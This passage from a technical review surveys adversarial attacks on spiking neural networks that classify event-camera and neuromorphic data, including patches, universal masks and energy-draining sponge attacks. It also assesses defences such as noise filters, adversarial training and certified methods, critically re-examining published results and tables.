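An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each input has to capture the events, run the optimisation and insert the result before the network processes them. SpikeFool needs about 2.4 seconds per 200 ms gesture slice. If the attacker held the stream back until each slice was ready, the first slice would reach the network more than two seconds late, and the delay would grow with every slice. After a minute, the attacker would have processed only about five seconds of the stream. Twelve processors working in parallel could stop the delay from growing, but the initial delay would remain.

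Faster algorithms alone would not make the attack work on a live stream. Backpropagation through time starts from the last time step, so the attacker needs the whole slice before computing anything. SpikeFool then adds many of its events near the beginning of the slice, which has already passed. The attacker would therefore have to delay the stream.

A universal perturbation avoids the delay because the attacker computes it in advance and applies the same pattern to whatever the camera records. It usually needs more events because it can't exploit the weak points of a particular recording.

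The frame attack by Marchisio and colleagues is a crude universal perturbation, and it worked well without gradients. A universal perturbation that needs gradients should therefore either use far fewer events or let the attacker choose which wrong answer the network produces.

### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a block of added events that covers a limited region of the picture and makes the network give a chosen answer. Büchel and colleagues adapted the idea from photographs and computed one patch for each of the 11 gesture classes. For each patch, the procedure was:

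1. Take a training sample that does not belong to the target class and place the patch at a random position within the area of the gesture.
2. Use projected gradient descent to change the events in the patch so that the network becomes more confident in the target class.
3. When the confidence passes a preset threshold, go on to the next sample with the patch in a new random position.

The algorithm goes through the training samples several times. The quantity it increases is the logarithm of the softmax output for the target class k,

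log( exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) )

where zⱼ is the network's output for class j. Raising this value increases the output for the target relative to all the others. The changing samples and positions keep the patch from working only on one recording or in one exact place.

Büchel and colleagues divided the 200 ms slices into 400 bins of 0.5 ms for this attack, because patches with coarser timing worked much worse on a chip. They then placed the patches at random positions in test recordings. As a control, they used random patches of the same size, where each pixel had a 50% chance of sending an event in each time step. The table gives the share of samples from other classes that the simulated network assigned to the target class.

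| Target class | Computed patch | Random patch |
|---|---|---|
| Right-hand wave | 99.0% | 80.7% |
| Air guitar | 92.3% | 12.6% |
| Hand clap | 90.3% | 18.8% |
| Left-hand wave | 89.8% | 77.0% |
| Right hand clockwise | 87.3% | 0% |
| Right hand counter-clockwise | 79.7% | 0% |
| Air drums | 79.1% | 0% |
| Other gesture | 64.7% | 16.6% |
| Arm roll | 63.6% | 0% |
| Left hand counter-clockwise | 51.5% | 0.6% |
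| Left hand clockwise | 49.7% | 3.6% |

The average success rate is 77% for the computed patches and 19% for the random ones. Most of the random patches' success comes from the two hand waves, where the computed patches did only 13 to 18 percentage points better. For the other nine classes, the averages are 73% and 6%, so the pattern of events inside the patch clearly matters for them.

The arm circles are the most informative case because only the motion separates the two directions, so a patch has to imitate some aspect of that motion to produce one and not the other. The right-hand patches did this well. The left-hand patches succeeded about 50% of the time, which could mean that they often resembled a left-hand circle with no clear direction, but Büchel and colleagues do not report which wrong answers the failed patches produced.

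#### How much of the effect is position

Büchel and colleagues also moved patches far from where the gesture would normally appear. The network still gave a wrong answer, but it usually chose the gesture normally made at the new position instead of the target. They think this happens because the network relies heavily on location, and they recommend larger networks that recognise a gesture wherever it happens.

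The results for the random patches support the same conclusion. Their success rates across the targets add up to 210%. If the same kind of random patch had been used for every target, the rates could add up to only about 110%, because the network assigns each sample to only one class. (The limit is slightly above 100% because each rate leaves out the samples that belong to the target class.) The random patches must therefore have differed between targets, in position or in size. If they appeared where the target gesture usually happens, position alone may explain why the network so often classified noise as a hand wave.

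An attacker who wants a particular answer from this network would therefore have to place the patch in the right part of the picture. On a network that relied less on location, the same patches might fail, or an attacker might find patches that work anywhere. The experiment used only one network, so it doesn't show which would happen.

#### How many events a patch needs

Büchel and colleagues report that patches need many more added events than SpikeFool, but they give no count. A rough estimate is possible for the random patches. If these also used 0.5 ms bins, each pixel in the patch produced about 200 events in a 200 ms slice. An original slice has roughly 10,000 events, so a random patch of 50 pixels would double the total.

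Timing raises another difficulty. Büchel and colleagues found that most of the events in the computed patches came in a large burst at the beginning of the recording. In the simulation, the patch always starts when the recording does. A live stream has no definite beginning unless the network resets its neurons at regular intervals, and the attacker would then have to know when the resets happen. The training procedure varied the position of the patch but not its starting time, so the success rates don't show how well a patch works when it starts late.

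### A universal mask over the whole picture

Raptis and Stratigopoulos removed the restriction to one region. Their universal perturbation is a sparse mask that can change cells at any pixel and in any time step. They accumulated the network's gradients over the dataset, converted the result into a single pattern of whole events, and combined that pattern with every recording. The attack succeeded on 81.66% of the N-MNIST recordings and 87.66% of the gestures. It changed more cells than their input-specific attack and succeeded less often.

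Their paper compares these results with those of the patches, but the success rates measure different things. A patch succeeds only if the network gives the answer the attacker chose, whereas the mask succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. Raptis and Stratigopoulos also built and tested the mask on the same dataset, while Büchel and colleagues computed the patches on training data and tested them on other recordings.

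The comparison is fairer if the attacker accepts any wrong answer and can therefore always use the best patch. The right-hand-wave patch worked on 99.0% of the samples from other classes. It would not cause errors on real right-hand waves, which are about one gesture in eleven, so it would fool the network on about 90% of all samples, slightly more than the mask did. Because the networks, recording lengths and event counts differ, the published figures don't show which attack is better.

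By the same calculation, the random patch for that class would fool the network on about 73% of the samples. A success rate of 87.66%, counting any wrong answer as a success, is therefore less impressive than it sounds. Showing what the gradients contribute would require testing random masks with the same number of events on the same network.

The mask also depends on exact timing because it assigns every event to a particular 1 ms step. N-MNIST is an unusually easy case for this mask, since each step always falls in the same phase of the motors' movement. People start and perform gestures at different times, but the mask still begins exactly when the recording does. An attacker who controls the sensor's driver might be able to keep that alignment. An attacker using a light in front of the camera would have to match the timing and also produce separate events at many scattered pixels.

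### Raising energy use without changing the answer

A universal perturbation can also make a spiking network do more computation without changing its answers, which security researchers call a sponge attack. In a battery-powered device, the extra computation would drain the battery faster, and the user might not notice anything wrong with the output.

The amount of work is usually expressed in synaptic operations. When a neuron fires, its spike travels along each of its outgoing connections, and at each one the chip looks up the weight and adds it to the receiving neuron's potential. Each of these additions is one synaptic operation. *SPEAR* (2025), a paper on reducing the size of spiking networks, gives the total as

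SynOps = Σₖ sₖ · cₖ

where sₖ is the number of spikes that neuron k fires and cₖ is the number of its outgoing connections. A neuron that fires 10 times and has 50 connections causes 500 operations. Definitions vary slightly. *NeuroBench* (2023), a benchmark for neuromorphic computing, counts only operations in which neither the weight nor the input is zero, so connections with zero weight don't add to the total.

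An ordinary dense network performs nearly the same number of operations for every input, so a fixed perturbation can do little to increase that number. The time and energy a spiking network uses depend on the input. Krithivasan and colleagues had already used this fact in 2022 to attack spiking networks that classify photographs. According to the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), they found that fetching weights and membrane potentials from memory takes up most of the running time, so more spikes mean more time and energy.

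#### The attack on individual inputs

*Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, which Raptis and Stratigopoulos published in July 2026, extends the idea to event data. Their input-specific version searches with Gumbel-Softmax, as their earlier attack did, but minimises a different loss:

L = w₁ · Var(x₀ − x) + w₂ · Σₙ max(0, T − Sₙ) + w₃ / (z + 10⁻⁷)

Here x₀ is the original recording and x the altered one, T is the number of time steps, Sₙ is the number of spikes from neuron n, and z is the number of output spikes for the class that the network originally predicted. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ balance the terms. The variance term penalizes changes to the input, and the last term rewards output spikes for the originally predicted class to preserve that prediction.

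The attack works through the middle term. A neuron can fire at most once per step, so Sₙ never exceeds T, and the sum is a constant minus the total number of spikes. Minimising it therefore maximises the spike count. The term gives a spike from a neuron with five connections the same value as one from a neuron with 500, although the second requires 100 times as many operations. Weighting each spike by its neuron's number of connections would target energy use more directly and might raise the number of operations further.

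#### The fixed mask

The universal version uses ten training samples per class. For each sample, Raptis and Stratigopoulos compute the gradient of the middle term with respect to the input, then average these gradients into one value g for each cell. They omit the term that preserves the network's answer because the class to preserve differs between samples, so the term's gradients would largely cancel out.

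They then rescale g to a standard deviation of 1 and give each cell the score

−ε · g + b

where a negative b keeps the mask sparse and ε sets how much the gradient matters. A random draw based on these scores decides which cells belong to the mask. Building the mask takes about a minute on a data-centre GPU. Applying it means flipping the same cells in every recording, which takes microseconds. The input-specific attack needed 4.6 seconds to find its best result for a 300 ms digit recording and about four minutes for a 1.45-second gesture.

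The table compares the two versions on the full test sets. The spoken digits come from the Spiking Heidelberg Digits.

| Dataset | Attack | Cells flipped | Network spikes | Synaptic operations | Same answer as before | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Input-specific | 5,494 | × 1.87 | × 1.50 | 99.5% | 98.2% → 97.7% |
| N-MNIST | Fixed mask | 2,936 | × 1.39 | × 1.19 | 91% | 98.2% → 90.2% |
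| Gestures | Input-specific | 54,569 | × 2.46 | × 2.60 | 98.5% | 86.7% → 85.2% |
| Gestures | Fixed mask | 30,465 | × 1.05 | × 1.09 | 89% | 86.7% → 81.1% |
| Spoken digits | Input-specific | 2,167 | × 1.80 | × 1.61 | 99.9% | 76.15% → 76.06% |
| Spoken digits | Fixed mask | 304 | × 1.33 | × 1.24 | 73% | 76.15% → 65.8% |

Across the three datasets, the input-specific attack multiplied the number of operations by 1.5 to 2.6 and hardly affected accuracy. The fixed mask multiplied operations by 1.09 to 1.24 and reduced accuracy by 5.6 to 10.35 percentage points. The mask had its largest effects on the spoken digits. On the two vision datasets, it multiplied operations by at most 1.19 and reduced accuracy by 5.6 to 8 points.

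An eight-point drop is a problem for an attack meant to go unnoticed. On N-MNIST, the network also first reached its final answer about 42 ms later on average with the mask, a delay of 14% of the recording. With the input-specific attack, it first reached its final answer 32 ms earlier.

Counting only the extra spikes, the mask achieved about 45% of the input-specific attack's effect on N-MNIST, 41% on the spoken digits and 3% on the gestures. Raptis and Stratigopoulos report higher figures, from 43% to 74%, because they divide the mask's spike multiplier by the input-specific attack's, for example 1.05 by 2.46 for the gestures. A mask that did nothing would have a multiplier of 1, so this method would give it 41% on the gestures.

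#### Large changes to the input

Neither version is sparse compared with the original events. An average N-MNIST recording has about 4,170 events, and the input-specific attack flips 5,494 cells. If nearly all the flips add events, the input more than doubles, while the network's spikes rise by only 87% and its operations by 50%. The fixed mask flips a number of cells equal to 70% of the original event count and raises operations by 19%. On these digits, the network's activity grows less than its input does, so the attack may do little more than feed the network extra events.

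The gesture results are different. At roughly 50,000 events per second, a 1.45-second recording has about 72,500 events. The input-specific attack makes a number of flips equal to about 75% of the event count and multiplies the operations by 2.6, which suggests that it found events with an unusually large effect. The fixed mask makes a number of flips equal to about 42% of the event count and increases the operations by 9%.

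The paper doesn't test random masks of the same size, although much of the N-MNIST mask may be random. For N-MNIST, b is −6, so in the usual two-option form of Gumbel-Softmax, a cell with a gradient of zero enters the mask with probability 1 / (1 + e⁶), or about 0.25%. The grid has 693,600 cells, so if most of the gradients are close to zero, about 1,700 of the 2,936 cells in the mask would be there by chance. The same calculation gives only about 100 cells for the gestures, where b is −13.

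#### From operations to energy

Raptis and Stratigopoulos also estimate how the extra work would affect energy use on Loihi 1, the predecessor of the Intel chip in the fall detector. They multiplied the number of operations by a published value of 23.6 picojoules per operation and did not measure energy on a chip. By this estimate, classifying one gesture takes 8.98 millijoules without an attack, 9.79 with the fixed mask and 22.22 with the input-specific attack. For N-MNIST, the corresponding figures are 3.40, 4.04 and 5.06 millijoules.

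The calculation leaves out the energy used to update membrane potentials and the static power that a chip draws whether or not neurons fire. The formula as written also counts only spikes from neurons inside the network, so it omits the operations that added input events cause directly in the first layer. The calculation may therefore underestimate the extra energy and overstate its share of the device's total consumption.

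A chip's static power can be much larger than its dynamic power, which depends on spikes. Davies (2019), in *Scaling up neuromorphic computing*, reported measurements of a gesture recognition system in which Loihi drew 36 milliwatts of static power and 7 milliwatts of dynamic power. If an attack raised that dynamic power by 9%, the chip's total power would rise by only 1.5%. Applying the input-specific attack's factor of 2.6 to the dynamic power would raise the total by about 26%. Davies's network was not the one under attack, so these percentages only indicate the scale.

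The energy per operation is also less certain than "23.6" implies. *Bottom-up and top-down approaches for the design of neuromorphic processing systems* (2021), a survey of chips, notes that designers have no standard way of measuring it. Some report the energy of one additional operation, after subtracting leakage and idle power. Others divide the chip's total power by the number of operations per second, so the result depends on how busy the chip is. For a research chip called ODIN, the value is 12.7 picojoules at maximum speed and 54 at the much slower pace of biological neurons. *Energy Aware Development of Neuromorphic Implantables* (2025) concludes that operation counts can't give an accurate energy estimate without details of the hardware.

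Raptis and Stratigopoulos calculate that a device classifying one gesture per second would use an extra 25.5 kilojoules, or about 7 watt-hours, in a year under the fixed mask. At the static power that Davies measured, a Loihi chip left on for the whole year would use about 315 watt-hours without processing any spikes.

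## Simulation experiments: defences and claims of natural robustness

Most of the networks in the experiments above had no defence. Some researchers have argued that spiking networks need less protection than other networks because they naturally resist adversarial attacks. Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues argued this in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (2020). Marchisio and colleagues summarise the early work as showing that discrete inputs, non-linear neurons and settings such as the threshold make spiking networks more robust than ordinary ones.

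The argument for natural robustness is strongest for small changes. If a neuron has a threshold of 1 and its potential rises from 0.6 to 0.65, its output stays at zero and the change does not reach the next layer. The leak also shrinks old disturbances. With a leak factor of 0.5, an extra 0.2 in the potential falls to about 0.006 after five steps. An ordinary network has no such cut-off, so a small change in the input can grow from layer to layer.

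Discrete inputs also make attacks harder. Suppose a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 sends a spike with probability 0.5 in each of ten steps. An attacker who brightens it by 8/255, a common limit for photographs, raises the expected number of spikes from 5 to 5.3. The count has a standard deviation of 1.6, so random variation masks the change in one pixel.

The protection is weaker when an attack changes many pixels together. Across 1,000 such pixels, the attacker adds about 314 spikes on average, while the standard deviation of the total spike count is only 50. Thresholds can also amplify a small change, since a rise in potential from 0.95 to 1.05 makes a neuron fire when it otherwise would not.

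The argument also fits event cameras poorly. As Büchel and colleagues point out, Sharmin and colleagues used only still images, whose brightness values they converted into random spike trains. An event camera's output needs no such conversion, so no random step hides the attack. The attacker changes whole events, and one event can be enough to make a neuron fire. The leak weakens the effect of old events, but it also makes the neuron sensitive to timing, and a retiming attack exploits that sensitivity.

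Undefended spiking networks are vulnerable to attack, even on still images. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, a spiking network classified 93.32% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With pixel changes of at most 8/255, accuracy fell to 14.05% under the one-step FGSM attack and to zero under seven-step PGD. On event data, several attacks have succeeded on nearly every sample. The retiming experiments gave mixed results on whether spiking networks are at least more robust than comparable non-spiking ones.

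### Robust networks and weak attacks

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the attacker had a poor gradient. The second cause, gradient masking, is a particular problem for spiking networks because every gradient attack on them relies on a surrogate gradient. *Attacking the Spike* notes that researchers have broken many published defences simply by computing the gradient correctly.

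Researchers often attack a network with the same surrogate that they used to train it. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can give "a false sense of security". In its tests, several surrogates are tried on each image, and the network counts as fooled if any of them works. This is a sensible precaution, given how much the choice of surrogate affected Lun and colleagues' success rates.

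Authors of defences commonly use a checklist to rule out masking. It treats the following results as warning signs:

- A one-step attack works better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack stronger.
- An attack without any limit fails to reach a success rate of about 100%.
- Gradient attacks cannot find adversarial examples.

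Three defences that pass all five checks are *HoSNN* (2023), which uses adaptive firing thresholds, *RSC-SNN* (2024), which adds randomness to the input coding, and the training method in *Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025). The HoSNN tests changed pixel values by up to 64/255, and the RSC-SNN checks with growing limits used CIFAR-10 photographs. Neither set of checks added or removed events.

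Passing the checklist shows that the gradient is useful, but a much better attack may still exist. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide evidence of this in *Random heterogeneous spiking neural network for adversarial defense*. They trained spiking networks with three earlier defences and attacked them in several ways, always with a limit of 8/255. The first defence was plain adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. The second added a penalty that limits how strongly the network amplifies changes (regularised adversarial training), and the third added one that makes the input gradient sparse. The table gives accuracy under attack. APGD is PGD with an automatically adjusted step size, and AutoAttack is a standard suite of several attacks.

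| Images | Defence | PGD, 10 steps | APGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 41.10% | 33.31% | 29.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularised adversarial training | 42.09% | 34.49% | 30.36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sparse gradients | 43.35% | 36.08% | 32.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | 20.08% | 15.99% | 12.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularised adversarial training | 23.89% | 19.17% | 15.14% |
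| CIFAR-100 | Sparse gradients | 21.47% | 17.04% | 13.82% |

Ordinary PGD overestimated every network's accuracy under attack. Relative to the accuracy measured with PGD, accuracy was 17% to 21% lower under APGD and 24% to 37% lower under AutoAttack. Yet all six networks would pass the first check on the list, because ten-step PGD lowered their accuracy more than FGSM did.

Randomness can also hide a network's weakness. Wang and colleagues' own defence randomly draws a new leak factor for every neuron each time the network runs, so the attacker computes the gradient on a slightly different network from the one that receives the attack. Attackers usually counter this by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation. Averaging over ten draws reduced accuracy under attack from 65.53% to 27.31% for one random defence on a non-spiking network, but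 only from 43.50% to 40.15% for Wang and colleagues' network.

Some of the defence's apparent benefit may still come from masking. Adding the random leak to plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy from 29.29% to 48.59% under AutoAttack, but only from 41.10% to 41.79% under PGD. AutoAttack was the strongest attack on the ordinary network and one of the weakest on the random one, probably because its methods compare losses between steps, which is difficult when the network changes each time. Wang and colleagues report the lowest accuracy across all attacks, 41.79%, as their main result, but a version of AutoAttack designed for this kind of randomness might reduce it further.

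Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* that vanishing gradients make the usual evaluations unreliable. They note that earlier work improved surrogates but left open how well the improved versions would work in strong attacks. They analyse how strongly gradients vanish under different surrogates and propose a surrogate with adaptive sharpness.

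### Keeping neurons away from the threshold

Gradient masking is especially hard to separate from real robustness when a defence works on the neurons' potentials. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* proposes such a defence, called Threshold Guarding Optimization. During training, it adds a penalty for each neuron whose potential u lies within a margin m of the threshold V:

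max(0, m − |u − V|)

With m = 0.3 and V = 1, a neuron with a potential of 0.9 adds a penalty of 0.2, while one at 0.6 adds nothing. The defence also adds random noise to every potential, so a neuron near the threshold fires with some probability instead of switching abruptly between silence and firing.

Moving potentials away from the threshold makes the network more stable, because a small disturbance is less likely to change whether a neuron fires. It also shrinks the surrogate gradient, which is largest at the threshold, so the attacker receives less information. Only the added stability would protect the network against an attacker with a better gradient.

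The results suggest that the second effect matters a great deal. On CIFAR-10, without adversarial training, the defence raised accuracy under FGSM from 14.05% to 51.40%. Under PGD, accuracy with the defence was 11.67% after seven steps and 0.45% after 40, so the defence mainly increased the number of steps the attack needed.

Adding adversarial training helped, but Threshold Guarding's advantage over other defences again shrank as the attack continued. On CIFAR-100, after seven steps of a version of PGD that tries several wrong classes, accuracy was 21.23% with Threshold Guarding and 16.88% with sparse gradients. After 40 steps, it was 7.40% and 7.33%, compared with 3.92% for plain adversarial training, so both methods still had some benefit.

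The paper also includes a small test on event data from CIFAR10-DVS. Adding Threshold Guarding to adversarial training raised accuracy from 72.2% to 74.1% on clean recordings and from 44.2% to 46.2% under 50-step PGD. If these tests used the paper's usual limit of 8/255, PGD changed cells by small fractions of an event, which no camera could produce. The more relevant test used the attack by Yao and colleagues, which edits raw events. Its success rate fell from 44.32% to 31.0%. This is a real improvement against that attack, but the paper includes no tests with several surrogates or with an attack adapted to the noisy neurons.

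### Noise filters

Event cameras produce some events even when nothing in the scene changes, and many systems filter these out before classification. Marchisio and colleagues tested whether two such filters could also remove adversarial events.

The background activity filter relies on the fact that a moving edge usually activates several neighbouring pixels within a short time, while noise tends to produce isolated events. For each pixel, the filter stores the time M(x, y) of the latest event at a nearby pixel. It removes a new event at time t if

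t − M(x, y) > T

where T is the longest permitted gap. A second setting, S, determines how far away a pixel may be and still count as nearby. For example, with T = 5 ms, the filter keeps an event if a neighbour fired 2 ms earlier and removes it if the last neighbouring event was 20 ms earlier. An event at the same pixel doesn't count as support.

The mask filter counts each pixel's events over the whole recording and removes all events from any pixel whose count exceeds a limit. This version has to wait until the recording ends, so a live system would need one that counts over short windows.

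Marchisio and colleagues first added random noise to the gesture recordings. At one noise level, the background filter improved accuracy by 64 percentage points. In *R-SNN* (2021), the same group proposed noise filters as a defence and reported accuracies above 90% on the gesture recordings and N-MNIST under attack.

*DVS-Attacks* tested more difficult cases. The table shows the accuracy of the gesture network, which was 92.04% without an attack or a filter.

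| Attack | No filter | Best background filter | Mask filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 15.15% | above 90% | high with a limit of 50 or more |
| Frame | 9.85% | little improvement | high with a large limit |
| Corner | 0% | 15.15% | high with a large limit |
| Dash | 0% | 28.41% | high with a large limit |
| Filter-aware dash, up to 50 steps per pixel | 7.95% | 59.09% | 71.21% with a limit of 25, below 23.5% with limits above 50 |

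The background filter fails against the frame, corner and dash attacks because their added events support one another. In the dash attack, for example, each event has a neighbour that fired at almost the same moment, a pattern the filter cannot distinguish from a moving edge. The sparse attack is easier to remove, perhaps because its changes are more scattered. It also produced fractional values in Büchel and colleagues' tests, so some of the recovery may come from converting the attacked data back into whole events.

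The mask filter easily catches pixels that fire in every time step, but the filter-aware attack keeps switching to new pixels. If it makes each pixel fire for 50 steps and the filter's limit is 100, the added activity at each pixel stays below the limit.

A defender can respond by lowering the limit, but this also removes real events. With a limit of 25, the filter reduced accuracy on clean gestures by more than 20 points, and accuracy under the filter-aware attack was 20.83 points below the original 92.04%. The filter therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the attack's effect but caused most of the remaining loss itself. On N-MNIST, even the best filter setting left accuracy at least 65 points below its original level.

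These attacks use simple patterns, and an attacker who knows the filter could do better. For example, a gradient attack could consider only events that would pass the filter, but Marchisio and colleagues did not test this. SpikeFool already tends to insert small clusters of events, many of which the background filter would probably keep.

#### Filters against retiming

Retimed events are hard to filter because they were all originally real events. Yu and colleagues tested three filters on binary gesture grids. One removes an event with probability p if the same pixel fired recently. The other two average each cell with its neighbours in time or space, also with probability p.

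Averaging over time with p = 0.1 reduced accuracy on clean recordings from 95.14% to 84.03%. The retiming attack with 4,000 moves still succeeded on 97.1% of the samples that the network otherwise classified correctly. The same filter reduced the success rate of the Sparse Dynamic Attack, which adds and removes events, from 100% to 35.5%. Strong spatial averaging stopped the retiming attack almost completely but reduced accuracy on clean recordings to about 23%.

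These filters may reduce accuracy less in a real system, where the network could be retrained on filtered recordings, which Yu and colleagues don't report doing. According to the paper, averaging over time applies to a whole recording with probability p, so accuracy should lie between its values at p = 0 (95.14%) and p = 1 (56.25%). But accuracy at p = 0.6 was 49.65%, so the filter must have worked differently from its description, and the exact trade-off is uncertain. The difference between the two attacks is still large enough to suggest that filters for added events offer little protection against moved events.

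### Adversarial training against added and removed events

Büchel and colleagues tested a form of adversarial training called TRADES, which penalises the network when an attack changes its output. In addition to the usual loss L, the network minimises the difference between its outputs for the original recording x₀ and the attacked recording x_adv:

L_rob = L + (β_rob / B) · D_KL( f(x_adv) ; f(x₀) )

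B is the number of samples in a training batch, and f(x) is the network's output. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two outputs are the same and grows as they become more different. The weight β_rob, which is unrelated to the neuron's leak β, controls how strongly training favours stability over accuracy.

SpikeFool would be too slow to run throughout training. Büchel and colleagues therefore trained the network with five steps of PGD, using a real-valued copy of each recording and a limit of 0.5 per cell, and then tested it with SpikeFool. These are the results on the gesture data:

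| β_rob | Test accuracy | SpikeFool success rate | Median cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 79.23% | 98.19% | 438 |
| 0.01 | 81.36% | 98.78% | 511 |
| 0.05 | 75.27% | 97.65% | 1,434 |
| 0.1 | 73.16% | 95.46% | 1,316 |

With the weight β_rob set to 0.05, the median number of changes SpikeFool needed was 3.3 times that for the ordinary network, and test accuracy fell by four percentage points. A gesture slice has roughly 10,000 events, so the median rose from about 4% of the events to 14%, which could make an attack much easier to notice. A weight of 0.01 improved accuracy, which Büchel and colleagues attribute to better generalization. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.1 reduced accuracy further without increasing the median.

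SpikeFool has no fixed limit on the number of changes it can make, so its high success rates do not mean that the defence failed. A test with a fixed limit would be more informative. With a limit of 500 changes, for example, SpikeFool would fool the ordinary network on more than half of the samples it attacks successfully without a limit, but it would fool the network with β_rob = 0.05 on fewer than half.

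The increase in the median could also overstate the protection. SpikeFool finds one set of changes that works, so its result is only an upper limit on how many changes an attacker needs. Adversarial training might have made the gradient less useful to SpikeFool without making the network equally robust to other attacks. Büchel and colleagues did not report testing the trained networks with Liang and colleagues' attack or with other surrogates. Attacks computed on another network would also help check for gradient masking.

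### Adversarial training against retiming

Yu and colleagues used their retiming attack during training. For every batch, they searched for moves that increased the loss, then adjusted the network's weights to reduce the loss on the retimed recordings. To save time, they searched with the soft version of the attack and converted the result into whole moves only at the end.

Separate gesture networks were trained under three limits: a jitter of one bin per event, a total shift of 8,000 bins, or 4,000 moves. The table gives accuracy under the 4,000-move limit. The values for networks without adversarial training are calculated from the published clean accuracies and attack success rates.

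| Grid | Limit in training | Clean | 1,000 moves | 2,000 moves | 4,000 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | No adversarial training | 95.14% | about 42% | about 12% | about 1% |
| Binary | Jitter of one bin | 22.92% | 19.45% | 16.67% | 10.42% |
| Binary | Total shift of 8,000 | 48.26% | 27.77% | 17.01% | 6.25% |
| Binary | 4,000 moves | 22.57% | 14.58% | 12.15% | 5.56% |
| Integer | No adversarial training | 94.79% | about 74% | about 56% | about 31% |
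| Integer | Jitter of one bin | 52.08% | 46.87% | 43.75% | 39.23% |
| Integer | Total shift of 8,000 | 68.75% | 68.40% | 64.58% | 55.56% |
| Integer | 4,000 moves | 72.22% | 70.49% | 64.58% | 51.38% |

On binary grids, adversarial training did more harm than good in most situations. It reduced clean accuracy from about 95% to between 23% and 48%, and the defended networks' accuracy under attack never exceeded 28%. Under an attack with 1,000 moves, the network without adversarial training still classified about 42% of the samples correctly, more than any of the three defended networks. Training clearly helped only against the largest attack, where the best defended network was about as accurate as random guessing among the 11 gestures.

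With 4,000 moves, the attack had a success rate of about 55% against the binary network trained on jitter, compared with 98.9% against the undefended network. These rates alone don't show that the defended network classified few recordings correctly even before the attack.

The integer-grid results are better. Training with a total-shift limit raised accuracy against 4,000-move attacks from about 31% to 55.56%, but lowered clean accuracy by 26 points. This could be worthwhile if large attacks were common, but not for a system that mostly receives ordinary recordings.

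Yu and colleagues suggest that the attack is so destructive during training that the network can't learn properly. The binary results fit this explanation, since 4,000 moves made the ordinary network wrong on nearly every sample. The permitted shifts were also far larger than a camera's normal timing noise. Training against shifts of a few milliseconds might reduce accuracy much less, but it would require finer time bins.

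Ordinary adversarial training also gave some protection against retiming on integer grids. Yu and colleagues compared several versions that changed the counts in cells or added and removed events. Averaged over nine retiming limits, the attack succeeded on 31% to 37% of samples against these networks, compared with about 51% for the network without adversarial training. The network trained against retiming under the total-shift limit averaged 20%, with clean accuracy of 68.75%.

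Combining the three retiming limits in one training procedure did not improve the results. On integer grids, averaging the three losses reduced clean accuracy to 37.50%, and using only the worst of the three reduced it to 15.97%. A TRADES version on binary grids had a slightly better balance between clean accuracy and robustness at some settings. One such network classified 53.47% of clean samples correctly, but the one-bin jitter attack succeeded on 74.03% of those, which left accuracy under attack at about 14%.

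### Guarantees instead of tests

Testing a defence against known attacks can't rule out that a stronger attack would succeed. Certified methods try to prove that no change within a given limit can alter the network's output. *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) applies certified training to spiking networks. One basic technique, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest values each neuron could have under any permitted attack, then passes these ranges to the next layer.

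If a neuron has no leak, a threshold of 1, a potential of 0.3 and a largest input weight of 0.6, one event added by an attacker can raise its potential to at most 0.9, so it is certain to stay silent. Two added events could raise it to 1.5, so the calculation for the next layer must allow for both silence and a spike, even if the attacker could not cause all the worst cases at once. These ranges tend to widen through the layers and time steps, until the method can no longer prove anything. Attacks on gesture slices typically change hundreds of events, so a useful guarantee would have to cover many more than the one or two in this example.

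Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a majority vote among the network's predictions, so it doesn't need to track every neuron. If one class wins by a large enough margin, a small change to the input can't change the result. The standard version adds Gaussian noise to an image and limits the change in L2, the square root of the summed squared changes. Gaussian noise would create fractional events in event data, so a version for binary grids would more naturally add and remove whole events at random. Running the network many times would also offset some of spiking hardware's energy savings.

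Yu and colleagues cite work by Mukhoty and colleagues (2024) that adapts both techniques to spiking networks with rate encoding, which turns each pixel's brightness into random spikes. A guarantee about brightness doesn't carry over to recordings from an event camera. For a binary grid, the guarantee would have to limit the number of added and removed events. It would still offer little protection against retiming, because moving an event counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so a guarantee for 200 changes would cover at most 100 moves.

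## Transfer experiments: attacks computed on one network and tried on another

An attacker who can't read a network's weights can train a substitute, compute an attack on it, and try the result on the real target. If the attack also fools the target, it transfers. Transfer matters even to an attacker who has the weights, because a neuromorphic chip runs a slightly altered copy of the simulated network. Transfer tests between two simulated networks give a first indication of how much such a mismatch weakens an attack.

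A transfer test has a source network, which supplies the gradients, and a target network, which receives only the finished adversarial input. The success rate should count only samples that both networks classify correctly without an attack. The baseline is an attack computed directly on the target.

### Event data: different networks with the same time bins

Yu and colleagues computed their retiming attack on VGGSNN and tried it on ResNet18 and SpikingResformer. All three are spiking networks, and all used gesture recordings divided into 10 bins.

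| Grid and limit | VGGSNN (source) | ResNet18 | SpikingResformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, every event may move one bin | 96.4% | 75.9% | 47.0% |
| Binary, total shift of 8,000 bins | 98.5% | 66.0% | 45.9% |
| Binary, 4,000 moves | 98.9% | 81.0% | 55.4% |
| Integer, every event may move one bin | 65.9% | 32.2% | 30.7% |
| Integer, total shift of 8,000 bins | 55.0% | 25.6% | 19.0% |
| Integer, 4,000 moves | 67.4% | 43.2% | 16.4% |
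| Integer, 8,000 moves | 95.9% | 65.9% | 31.5% |

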